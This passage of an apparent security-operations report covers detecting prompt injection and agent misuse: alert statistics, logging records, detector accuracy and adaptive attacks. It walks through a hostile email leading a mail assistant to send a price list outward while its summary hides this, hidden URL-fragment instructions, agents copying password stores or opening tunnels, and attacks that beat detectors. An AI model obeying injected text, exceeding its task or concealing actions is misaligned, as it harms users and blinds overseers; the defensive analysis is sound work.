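The percentages describe only the machines where a rule fired, so they don't show how often agents behave like this. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines that ran an agent without triggering a rule. The percentages also depend on the choice of rules. Among rules that record activity without blocking it, the largest categories were evasion, at 38.5%, and communication resembling an attacker's remote control, at 34.0%. Sophos calls the study a first pass over a short period.

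### The right name in the log

Like Ruth's mail assistant, a coding agent on a laptop acts under its user's name. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) notes that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now the analyst first has to find out whether an agent did it. The program's name may not help, because Google's Gemini CLI, for example, shows up as Node, a program that also runs many other applications.

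Cloud integrations have a similar problem. Klue's integration service normally uses its customers' tokens to connect to their Salesforce records. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* reports that on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to insert code into that service and collected the customers' Salesforce tokens. The next day, Salesforce told Klue about suspected unauthorised activity coming from the service.

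This activity looked more like normal activity than the Drift thefts did, in which many of the attacker's requests came through Tor. It involved the expected application and came from the vendor's own service, so a list of permitted network addresses might not have stopped it. Salesforce still noticed within about a day. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) credits its security teams with detecting unusual activity involving the Klue app, but doesn't specify what was unusual.

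A valid identity therefore hides who is acting, but the attacker's actions may still look unusual. Salesforce was probably also better placed than any of the victims to detect the attack, because it can compare the same integration across many customers. A single customer sees only its own records, and a careful attacker may try to keep those looking normal. Cloudflare believes the Drift attacker looked up Salesforce's request limits to stay within them and avoid detection.

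### How many AI-related alerts are attacks

The best public figures on how rare these attacks are among alerts come from Intezer, a company that sells automated triage. In August 2026 Fishbein reported on 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers, of which about 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer sorted them by the activity behind them:

| Category | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
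| Noise | 94.1% | A developer's coding agent trips a rule written for malware |
| Unsafe use | 5.8% | An agent runs with its permission prompts switched off |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A phishing email uses the name of an AI company |

None of the real attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. The examples are mostly phishing, such as a fake invitation to advertise on Google's Gemini and a payment request that mentioned a contract with Anthropic. The data may therefore contain no detected cases of the prompt injection or token theft that Brennick has to worry about.

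Unsafe use exposes the organisation without any attacker being involved. One agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file to get a single token. Another opened a tunnel that made a service on the developer's machine reachable from the internet. These events deserve a response, so the 94.1% is a better measure of wasted effort than the 99.98% of alerts that weren't attacks.

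Severity labels did little to separate real threats from harmless activity. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" verdicts because a coding agent was setting up its working environment. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop application set off a ransomware alert at several companies. Ignoring low-severity alerts would also miss some real incidents. The Hacker News (2026) describes an earlier Intezer study of 25 million alerts of all kinds, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had started as low-severity or informational alerts.

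The 0.02% figure warrants caution for two reasons. Intezer benefits commercially from the conclusion that most alerts are noise that people shouldn't have to read. The data also excludes attacks that set off no alert, which is a serious gap for token theft because the evidence may be in service logs that the SOC doesn't collect.

Misclassified alerts could also change the figure a lot. The earlier Intezer study reported 98% accuracy for its system. If 2% of the verdicts on these 73,000 alerts were wrong, that would be about 1,460 errors, roughly a hundred times the number of real attacks. Some cases are hard to classify even after inspection. Fishbein's section on real attacks includes an incident in which Cursor dumped a program's memory with a technique attackers use to steal passwords, although she thinks Cursor was probably trying to fix a bug.

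Fishbein reports that alerts increased by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, and elsewhere reports an 18-fold increase in six months. The figures cover different periods, and the lower one is more reliable because reporting was stable across regions only from February to June. Neither figure shows that attacks increased, because both measure growth in alerts.

Sophos instead started its count with cases its analysts were already handling. In the year to June 2026, its managed-response service tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and Sophos confirmed 34 of them (40%) as adversarial. Intezer's figure was 0.02%, and the difference is mainly because much of the noise is removed before a case reaches Sophos' service. Sophos also counted attackers' own use of AI, which leaves few traces. It warns in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably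 higher than any vendor can prove.

### Why a good check still raises mostly false alerts

If 0.02% of 73,000 alerts are real attacks, there are about 15 of them. Suppose a SOC had a check that caught 95% of real attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else. It would catch about 14 attacks and wrongly flag about 730 other alerts, so its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, would be about 2%. A check that caught all 15 would have almost the same precision, because false alerts would still far outnumber true ones.

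Only a lower false-positive rate makes much difference. For an alert to be at least as likely true as false, the check could raise no more than about 14 false alerts across the 72,985 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. This is close to the share of real attacks because a check that catches nearly every attack raises about as many true alerts as there are attacks, and the false alerts cannot outnumber them.

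| Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 14 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 14 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 15 | 14 | 49% |
| 0.002% | 1 or 2 | 14 | 91% |

Published tests have not shown that detectors can reach the false-positive rate needed for even odds here, which is about 0.02%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models on web pages with and without injections. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate, but it still wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 4.8% of harmless pages, about 200 times the rate needed. Some of Liu's detectors did much better, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,533 harmless results in a customer-service test. But no false alarms in 1,533 results is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. A test would need roughly 15,000 harmless items with no false alarms to show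 a rate below 0.02%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the same effect on records of agents' tool calls. They found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in eleven earlier evaluations, far more than a SOC would encounter. They then tested detectors at an assumed attack rate of 2%. One simple detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one, even though it ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time.

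That detector also flagged harmless sessions more often when they were designed to look suspicious (39%) than when they were ordinary (12%). All 73,000 of Intezer's alerts had already looked suspicious enough to trip a rule, so a check with a 1% false-positive rate in general use would probably flag more than 1% of the harmless ones.

A check with low precision can still be useful. The imagined check would reduce 73,000 alerts to about 744, which an analyst could read in a few weeks, and would miss only one real attack. It would be a poor trigger for automatic action, though, because a SOC that suspended an assistant at every alert would interrupt about 51 harmless tasks for each attack it stopped.

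### Whether more context removes the difficulty

The problem may lie mostly in old rules and logs that record too little. Fishbein defines noise as legitimate activity that triggers a detection rule written before AI agents existed, and among the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were benign. Sophos found that a rule more than five years old, written to catch a technique attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands, was firing on commands that agents had written in a similar style, and has since adjusted the rule.

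A little more information would have resolved many of the false alarms. The Claude installer had a valid signature from its maker, and the Python download came from python.org. One apparent remote-control connection on a developer's machine was a Codex agent starting a program that communicated only with that same machine. The objection is therefore largely right about ordinary agent work that looks like an intrusion, but whether to relax the old rules for agents is a separate decision.

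The objection is weaker when an analyst already knows that an agent was responsible and has to work out who was directing it. The security company Elastic investigated one such case on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Over several days, its software had recorded tunnelling programs arriving on the machine and a rise in activity by AI tools. On 23 July a Claude Code session, running with its permission prompts reduced, did the following:

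1. It repeatedly tried the login page of a temporary web address until the page responded, then signed in with a username and password.
2. It retrieved figures on spending and advertising from the application behind that address.
3. It opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet.
4. It installed background jobs to keep the connection alive, one of which ran every 60 seconds.

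Elastic reconstructed this sequence and still found two plausible explanations. A developer might have been using the agent to publish a private dashboard and check that it worked, or someone might have been setting up lasting access to the machine. Some of the status messages were in Russian, but that is not evidence of an attack. Elastic advises analysts to record both explanations and keep such alerts at high severity. Its account relies on endpoint records and doesn't include what the user asked Claude Code to do, which could well have shown which explanation was right.

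Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that does have the user's request. It gives a language model the request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. This context helps detection. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 93% of the time, while detectors trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance.

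The monitor still raised too many false alerts. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of the hijacked sessions and 3.8% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about a third of its alerts would be real. At Intezer's rate of 0.02%, fewer than one in 200 would be, though this comparison is rough because sessions and alerts are different units. On another benchmark, the same monitor flagged 31% of the harmless sessions.

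Liu also found that adding the user's request doesn't always improve a detector. Two general-purpose models that received the request caught between 54% and 78% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best specialised detectors caught more without it. The false-alarm rate of a small detector called Sheltron rose from 11% to 26% on AgentDojo when Liu added the request, though Liu supplied it through an input that Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe for this purpose.

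Context helps most when it provides a check whose errors are independent of the original alert's. If such a check also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts, requiring both checks to flag an event would leave about 14 true alerts and 7 false ones, raising precision from 2% to about 65%. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real checks seldom have independent errors. An unusual but harmless task tends to look odd in several ways at once.

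A record of the user's request is also more helpful when the request is specific. Ruth asked only for a summary, so an email with the price list attached was plainly outside the task. If she had asked her assistant to deal with the morning's customer requests, sending a price list to someone who claimed to be a customer would have been part of the task. The analyst would then have to find out who really sent the incoming email.

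## What has to be recorded before anything can be detected

An analyst can compare an assistant's action with its user's request only if some system recorded both. Telemetry is data that a system automatically produces about its own operation and sends elsewhere for storage and analysis. An AI application's telemetry should cover what the model received, what it returned and what the surrounding software then did. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full input and output as well as its tool use and API calls. Failed calls are also worth logging, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and their early attempts may appear only as errors.

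### The records an investigator needs

| Record | Contents | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Exact text, user and time | What the user asked for |
| Retrieved content | Text, source, time and hash | Which outside text reached the model, and from whom |
| Model output | Answers and requested tool calls | What the model chose to do |
| Tool call | Tool, arguments, result and any error | What the software actually did |
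| Credential | An identifier for the token or key, never its value | Which access the action used, and what to revoke |
| Task identifier | One value shared by all the records above | Which records belong together |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If an attacker removed hidden instructions from a web page after an agent had read it, the hash would show that the page had changed, but only a saved copy would show what the agent received. For Brennick's assistant, the software should hash each email after converting it to plain text, because the model receives that version. It should also keep the message's identifier so an analyst can find the original.

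The task identifier already exists in some products. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the logging documentation for its office agent Cowork, describes an identifier called prompt.id. Every model request and tool call that follows from one user prompt carries the same value, so a single search retrieves the records for the whole task.

### Which record exposes which route of injection

Zhang and colleagues use their eight-stage workflow to match records to the places where an injection can enter. The workflow resembles the cycle of Brennick's assistant.

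| Route of injection | Where it enters | Records that can expose it | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types it | The user's request (stage 1) and the prompt sent to the model (3) | The raw prompt | Orders to ignore earlier rules, or imitations of the marks that separate instructions from data |
| A document store supplies it | Retrieval during stage 3 | Document identifiers, sources, ages, hashes and text | A recently altered document, or one that keeps turning up before violations |
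| A tool or service returns it | The list of tools (stage 2), the prompt (3), tool results (5) and the new prompt that includes them (6) | The result's fields, lengths and wording, and its position in the prompt | Sentences in a field meant for yes or no, or commands where the application expects data |
| An earlier session saved it in memory | The prompts sent to the model (stages 3 and 6) | A log of memory changes, and the entries behind each answer | An entry from an unexpected author |

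Stage 2 is easy to overlook. The tool list includes descriptions written by whoever runs each tool, and the model reads these before starting the user's task. Position in the prompt matters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, models are more likely to follow text near the end.

This position paper has no field test, so it provides no evidence on how many attacks these records would expose or how many harmless events would show the same signs. Some of the records would also be of little use to Brennick. An email's body is free text, so a hostile paragraph in it breaks no rule about field types. Recording the email's source would be more useful, because it would show that the text came from a stranger.

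### The attack on Ruth's assistant in two sets of logs

In the attack on Ruth Calder's assistant, a hostile email made the assistant send the customer price list to an outsider. The mail provider's audit log has two entries for what the assistant did:

| Time | Application | Account | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05:08 | Mail assistant | Ruth Calder | Read 14 messages |
| 11:06:02 | Mail assistant | Ruth Calder | Sent one message to an outside address |

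An analyst who opened the sent message would find the price list attached but still wouldn't know why the assistant had sent it.

With the agent's own records joined to the other logs, the same minute looks like this:

| Time | Agent's record | Matching entry elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05:03 | Ruth asks for a summary of the morning's mail | None |
| 11:05:08 | Tool call to read mail, which returns 14 messages with their senders and identifiers | Mail provider: 14 messages read |
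| 11:05:31 | Tool call to search the shared files for a price list | File store: search |
| 11:05:36 | Tool call to open the price list | File store: file opened |
| 11:06:02 | Tool call to send the price list to an outside address | Mail provider: message sent |
| 11:06:09 | Summary for Ruth, with no mention of the sent message | None |

The joined view adds these facts:

- Ruth had asked only for a summary.
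- The assistant began looking for the price list after it had read the 14 messages.
- The recipient's address appears in one of those messages and nowhere else in the model's context.
- The assistant's answer gave Ruth no sign that it had sent anything.

The matching address is the strongest evidence that the email caused the action, but it isn't proof. An analyst can find the match only by reading the text of the messages. The SOC could test the explanation by running the saved context in a safe copy of the assistant, with and without the suspect message, and repeating each test several times because the model's output varies.

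Joining the logs can be difficult because the mail provider has no reason to record the agent's task identifier. If the mail service returns an identifier for each message it sends and the agent logs it, the analyst can match the records exactly. Otherwise the analyst has to match them by time, which works poorly when an assistant handles several tasks at once.

Joined logs also help detect stolen tokens. If a thief used the assistant's token from another server, the mail provider's log would contain requests with no matching tool call. This comparison works only if the assistant's records are complete.

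### Telling a user's action from an agent's

The provider's log shows the assistant's name for anything sent with the assistant's token, and can show the name of Ruth's ordinary mail program when she sends an email from it herself. Coding agents' logs often don't make this distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't use a separate service account in a session that a developer starts, so its logs attribute every command and file edit to the developer.

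One remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot have fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, alongside the user's identity. An analyst can then find what a particular agent did and which user it was working for.

Agent identities can't always be traced to a person, though. Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that people call on in Slack channels, works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, so Anthropic advises customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who gave it a task. If Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through another company's cloud, including Google's, its records identify only the installation and the session unless the customer adds the user's name. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's investigation playbook flags agents that don't require users to sign in, because their activity may be hard to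 attribute to a named user.

A search of cloud sessions by user leaves out any session that belongs to an agent, according to Anthropic's *Elenca le sessioni remote*. An analyst who searched only for Ruth's sessions could therefore miss an agent's activity and wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

Process lineage, the record of which program started which, can separate a developer's commands from an agent's on a laptop even when both run under the same name. Claude Code can also pass an identifier to the commands it starts, so that other programs can attach records to the same task. This tracing feature, which Anthropic describes as a beta, is off by default and works only with programs that read the identifier. When an agent installs a background job, as happened on the Mac that Elastic investigated, lineage doesn't link the job to the agent, because the operating system's scheduler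 starts the job later and is recorded as its parent.

The clearest way to separate an agent's actions from a person's is to run the agent in an isolated environment that no person uses, because everything that happens there is the agent's doing. Anthropic runs Cowork's cloud sessions in such environments on its own servers, but these are outside the customer's network, so the customer's endpoint detection and network logs don't cover them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gap. According to Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, its cloud tasks produce no telemetry on the user's device, and OpenAI's logs arrive too late to block anything.

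None of these methods can show whose words an agent was following, so an analyst still needs the request and the retrieved content.

### What products record today

Many products record that someone used an AI application but leave out what the model received. Microsoft (2026) describes its approach as "metadata-first", recording who used an AI service, when, and which resources were involved.

Organisations with auditing enabled get audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot without further setup. Microsoft says each record identifies the files and emails Copilot accessed and flags any in which Microsoft detected an indirect injection. That flag could lead an analyst straight to a hostile email, but it depends on Microsoft's detector, and the EchoLeak attack was designed to get past Microsoft's filter.

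The audit record contains only identifiers for the prompt and response, not their text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes this as a deliberate choice. TechInformed reports that investigators who need the text have to use Purview eDiscovery, a tool built for legal and compliance searches, or another Purview product that monitors data in AI applications. A SOC should therefore arrange access to these tools before an incident. To have Microsoft audit other vendors' AI applications, a company has to enable pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft keeps the resulting records for 180 days.

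Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running AI models, can record complete requests and responses together with the identity that made each call. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* documents three limits:

- The logging is off by default.
- It covers only calls through one of the service's addresses, called bedrock-runtime. A developer who uses the newer bedrock-mantle address leaves no invocation log.
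- A request or response over 100 KB goes into separate storage, and the log entry contains only a reference to it.

An agent's context grows as it reads documents, so the requests with the most outside text are the most likely to exceed the size limit and be missing from the SIEM. Bedrock also records which cloud account or role called the model, but that identity may belong to the application rather than to the employee using it.

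Claude Code can send detailed events to a SIEM, but a company has to set this up. By default, the events record a prompt's length but not its text, and they omit the arguments of tool calls. An administrator can add both, though one main field cuts off individual arguments at 512 characters. To record the results of tool calls, where an indirect injection would usually arrive, the administrator also has to turn on the beta tracing feature and a separate content setting. Recording results from MCP tools and web searches requires a recent version of the program as well. A company could easily believe that it has full logging, then find during an investigation that it recorded every command but none of the text that led to them.

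Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, if a company restricts Cowork's network access without allowing the address of its log collector, Cowork silently drops the events. With Claude Code, a setting in a project's files can switch off an export unless an administrator has fixed that setting centrally. Anthropic suggests submitting a prompt after setup and checking that the event arrives. A SOC could repeat this test regularly, since a later change can break the export.

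OpenAI and Anthropic also keep records of their business products on their own servers. OpenAI announced log files that nobody can alter and that become available within minutes in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Elastic says these logs include conversations, Codex tool calls, and requests to connected applications with the responses, which are most of the records in the list above. But Enkrypt AI notes that the logs don't cover applications a company builds on OpenAI's API.

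Similarly, Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives Claude Enterprise customers the text of chats and transcripts of agent sessions, while a company with only a developer account gets a feed of account activity. Even enterprise customers don't get transcripts of local sessions covered by a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the content. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta of the transcripts that excluded sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A company using one of those clouds would have to rely on the cloud provider's logs or on Claude Code's own events.

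OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting telemetry, could make these records easier to combine. Its conventions for generative AI define common names for the model, the messages and the tool calls. One of its examples puts the user's question and the resulting tool call in the same field, which is convenient for an investigator. But Greptime (2026) reported in May that the conventions were still in development, with no public date for a stable version. Until they are stable, a renamed field could break a detection rule without producing an error. Products that export through OpenTelemetry don't necessarily follow the conventions either. Claude Code, for example, leaves cached text out of its count of input tokens, whereas the conventions include it, so the same threshold for unusual usage would flag different amounts of usage in Claude Code and in a product that follows the conventions.

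### Tools that send the SOC nothing

Employees also use AI tools their company has never approved. Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site and asks one of these tools to summarise it. The link ends with a # sign followed by hidden instructions. Browsers never send this part of an address, called the fragment, to the website, but the AI tool puts the whole address into the model's context, and the model writes a slanted summary.

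The news site's log would show an ordinary visit, and the company's network logs of the request to the site wouldn't include the fragment. The instructions would still be in the email that delivered the link, but nobody would have a reason to look there unless the summary seemed wrong.

Microsoft recommends using software to detect unapproved AI applications from their network traffic, then blocking them or bringing them under the company's controls. This software can show that the analyst used the tool, but not what the tool's model received. Brennick could also check its mail provider's consent records for unfamiliar applications, although a summariser that needs no account or access to company data would not appear there.

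### The cost of logging full text

Logging the full text is often the only way to work out why an agent acted, but it creates a second copy of everything the agent reads. Ruth's inbox contains personal information about customers and colleagues, and logging it would let anyone with access to the SIEM search it. Employees may also ask an assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager. In an older version of its conventions, OpenTelemetry advised against capturing user input and model output by default because they may be sensitive and take up a lot of space.

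Secrets are the more immediate danger for a SOC. When Claude Code logs tool details, it can record complete commands, including any passwords in them. Leaving the text out doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it, according to Anthropic. In the Cursor incident, the attacker found working credentials in stored records of agent sessions. Logged text can also contain injections, which matters if the SOC later has a model read its logs.

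Logs grow quickly because each request to the model repeats the context so far. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the context starts at 20 KB and every step adds 10 KB. The final request is 210 KB, but all 20 requests total 2,300 KB. If each of Brennick's 400 employees ran 20 such tasks a day, the firm would store about 18 GB daily. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards by its hash would reduce that to less than 2 GB.

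A firm like Brennick would probably do best to send metadata, hashes and the important tool arguments, such as recipients and filenames, to the SIEM for every task. The full text can go to a separate store that analysts open only for an investigation. This keeps most personal information out of daily triage but still lets the SOC find the hostile email. The store should record who reads it. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* describes an equivalent in which every query to the compliance records is itself recorded.

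Software can also remove passwords and keys before it stores the text, but an investigator may need to know which secret an agent leaked. Replacing each secret with a hash would preserve that information. An attacker can recover a short password from an ordinary hash by hashing likely guesses until one matches, so the software should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key held elsewhere.

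The firm also has to decide how long to keep the full text. Deleting it after a week would limit the privacy risk and the damage from a break-in, but companies often learn about an attack much later. Notion heard from Fireworks 27 days after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials. Even keeping the text for a month would have left Notion only a few days to copy the relevant records.

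## Detecting prompt injection from the text itself

A company that records what its AI applications read can also run that text through a text detector, a program that estimates whether a piece of text contains a prompt injection. A detector that runs before the model receives the text can block an attack as well as report it, while one that runs on stored logs can only raise an alert.

### Phrase patterns, trained classifiers and model judges

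*Send a SCOUT First* (2026), which proposes a way to choose a detector for each input, lists many designs. A SOC is most likely to come across these:

| Detector | What it examines | Where it usually runs | What the SOC receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase pattern | The characters of the text | In a gateway, or as a SIEM rule over logged text | The phrase that matched and the record containing it |
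| Trained classifier | One piece of text, usually without the user's request | In a gateway, on each message or document | A score, and an alert if the score passes a threshold |
| Model judge | The text, written instructions and sometimes the user's request | In a gateway for suspicious text, or on stored logs | A verdict with a written reason |

A gateway is software that every request to the model passes through.

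Phrase matching searches text for wording that attackers are known to use, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. It takes very little computing power, and an analyst can tell at once why it raised an alert. But an attacker can evade it by rewording the order, switching languages or encoding the text.

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so it can recognise attacks whose wording isn't on a list of known phrases. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a setup in which the classifier receives one piece of text at a time, keeps no record of earlier ones and gets no information about what the application's model does next. An instruction split across two emails could therefore go undetected if each half looks harmless on its own.

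A model judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions to look for injections. It can assess whether a sentence is out of place in a supplier's invoice and explain its verdict. However, each check requires another model call, and the attacker's text enters the judge's context, so the attacker can try to inject the judge too. Some systems reduce the compute needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight detector checks everything and passes only suspicious text to one that needs more compute.

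A detector that checks only what Ruth Calder types would never receive the fake tyre statement. To catch indirect injections, Brennick would have to check every email, document and tool result, nearly all of which are harmless.

Somebody has to choose the score above which a classifier raises an alert. Shire and Kim tested a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect). It wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security-related topics that they had taken from public collections. They then tried every threshold on the three types of classifier they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of those texts. Shire and Kim chose the texts to provoke false alarms, so the everyday rate should be lower, but a SOC's own mail is full of security-related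 text.

When Shire and Kim added harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data, false alarms almost disappeared on similar examples but remained common on texts from public collections. They didn't test training on text from the same source as the false alarms, which a SOC could try with its own text.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests a detector for jailbreak prompts on types of attack unlike its training data, and shows how much detection can depend on the threshold. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught every example of two types and none of the 60 examples of another. At 0.03 it caught all 60, though a lower threshold normally means more false alarms. The detector caught only 7% of encoded prompts when the software did not decode them first.

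### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect injections in Common Crawl, the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used. Each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages. Google used a cascade:

1. Pattern matching picked out pages with common injection phrases.
2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of the suspicious text and judged whether it fitted the rest of the page.
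3. People reviewed the results.

Google needed the later steps because simple searches returned mostly harmless pages, such as research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem. Only about half of their pattern matches were real instructions.

Most of the injections that remained were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought many of the malicious ones were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found few signs of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

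The search method partly explains why the injections found were unsophisticated. A carefully disguised injection wouldn't contain a common phrase, so it wouldn't have reached Gemini or the human reviewers. Google acknowledges that its approach could miss uncommon wording, and the archive also leaves out most social media. So although the scan is good evidence of crude attempts, it only weakly suggests that more sophisticated ones are absent.

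Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't say how many pages the percentage is based on, and if the starting number was small, a handful of new sites could account for the rise. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to automate their work.

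### Rules for attacks spread over several messages

An attacker who talks to a chatbot directly may send several harmless-looking messages to learn what it refuses before attempting an attack. A detector that checks each message separately can't recognise the sequence, but a SIEM can, because it already combines events over time. Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, built such a system around Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Their gateway filtered requests by keyword and sent a record of each one to Elastic's SIEM, where four rules examined each session over 60 seconds:

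- **Keyword burst.** The session contains more than three phrases that try to override the model's instructions.
- **Refusals.** The model refuses requests at a rate more than two standard deviations from normal.
- **Token spike.** A request is more than one and a half times as long as the recent median.
- **Risky source.** Documents linked to earlier attacks appear in more than two sessions.

They also added an anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. They trained it on 1,200 harmless interactions and no attacks. It uses seven measurements, including the length of the request, the model's response time and the entropy of the answer (roughly, how unpredictable its text is).

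The test used 900 malicious prompts and 200 harmless ones from public collections. In this table, the number of false alarms from the rules is calculated from the precision that Alshammari and Alsaleh report.

| System | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 (54%) | 6 (3%) |
| With the four SIEM rules | 567 (63%) | 14 (7%) |
| With the anomaly detector as well | 729 (81%) | 22 (11%) |

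The anomaly detector added twice as many detections as the rules did. It also cut the average detection time from 4.1 to 2.3 seconds because it could flag a single request without waiting for a pattern.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in a live SOC. Alshammari and Alsaleh estimate 110 a month for a service that handles 10,000 queries a day, but 11% of 10,000 is 1,100 a day. At their figure of 15 minutes per false alarm, reviewing them would take 275 hours of work a day, or about 34 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The reported precision of 97% isn't a reliable guide to live use, because it depends on a test in which 82% of the prompts were attacks.

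The study also provides little evidence about attacks that are actually spread over several messages. The rules depend on which prompts belong to the same session, but Alshammari and Alsaleh don't explain how they grouped them. They report that the share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 19%, but these figures are identical to the shares of attacks the system missed, so they aren't separate evidence of reduced harm.

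Only 180 of the malicious prompts were indirect injections, the kind Brennick has to worry about most, and the risky-source rule caught only five more attacks. The test covered one small model and included no attackers who adapted to the system. Some of the attacks the system missed asked for plainly worded answers, which lowered the entropy that the anomaly detector measures. Alshammari and Alsaleh recommend running the system without blocking at first, so that operators can adjust it to their own traffic.

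### Model refusals as a signal

The four rules added 81 catches, of which 41 came from the refusal rule, 28 from the keyword rule and seven from the token rule. Refusals are useful because the model has already assessed the request, so the gateway only has to record the result. A single refusal is weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary users sometimes make requests that a model refuses, but a run of refusals in one session can mean that someone is testing the model's limits.

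Refusals indicate only failed attempts. An attack that works on the first try produces no refusal, and an attacker who finds wording that works will stop triggering them. A run of refusals that ends with the model complying may therefore deserve more attention than one that continues.

The signal is also weaker for an assistant like Brennick's, because when it ignores an instruction in an email, it usually gives Ruth only the summary she asked for. The developer could tell it to report suspicious text in a separate field that goes to the SIEM, but the model would have to notice the text first.

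The normal refusal rate can change when a vendor updates its model. Alshammari and Alsaleh suggest comparing refusal rates, request lengths and response times with past figures every month. They treat a lasting change of more than 10% as a sign that the model or its instructions may have changed. Without this check, an update could set off the rule for hundreds of ordinary users or stop it from firing.

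### How detectors fare against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a detector on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using automated attacks that adapted to each defence. The attacks repeatedly generated text, tried it against the defence, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

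Four of the 12 were text detectors. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags so much text, since it also raised many false alarms in Liu's tests. Many successful injections read like ordinary company procedure, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors couldn't flag such text without raising many more false alarms.

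People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in a contest that Nasr and colleagues organised and produced 123 successful injections against the detectors' strictest setting. On a selection of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group found a successful attack every time.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the automated search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt and had plenty of computing power. Someone who emails Brennick gets no score and may not learn whether the assistant read the message. But an attacker who guesses which public detector Brennick uses can run a copy at home and practise on it. Keeping the design secret may not help much either. Attacks on MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden test, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know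 the design and 95% when the attacker did.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, had already bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to read the code of three defences, including MELON, and write attacks against them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. This suggests that attackers may no longer need much expertise to adapt their attacks to a defence. In *SelfGrader* (2026), 93% of the jailbreak prompts from one adaptive method got past Prompt Guard.

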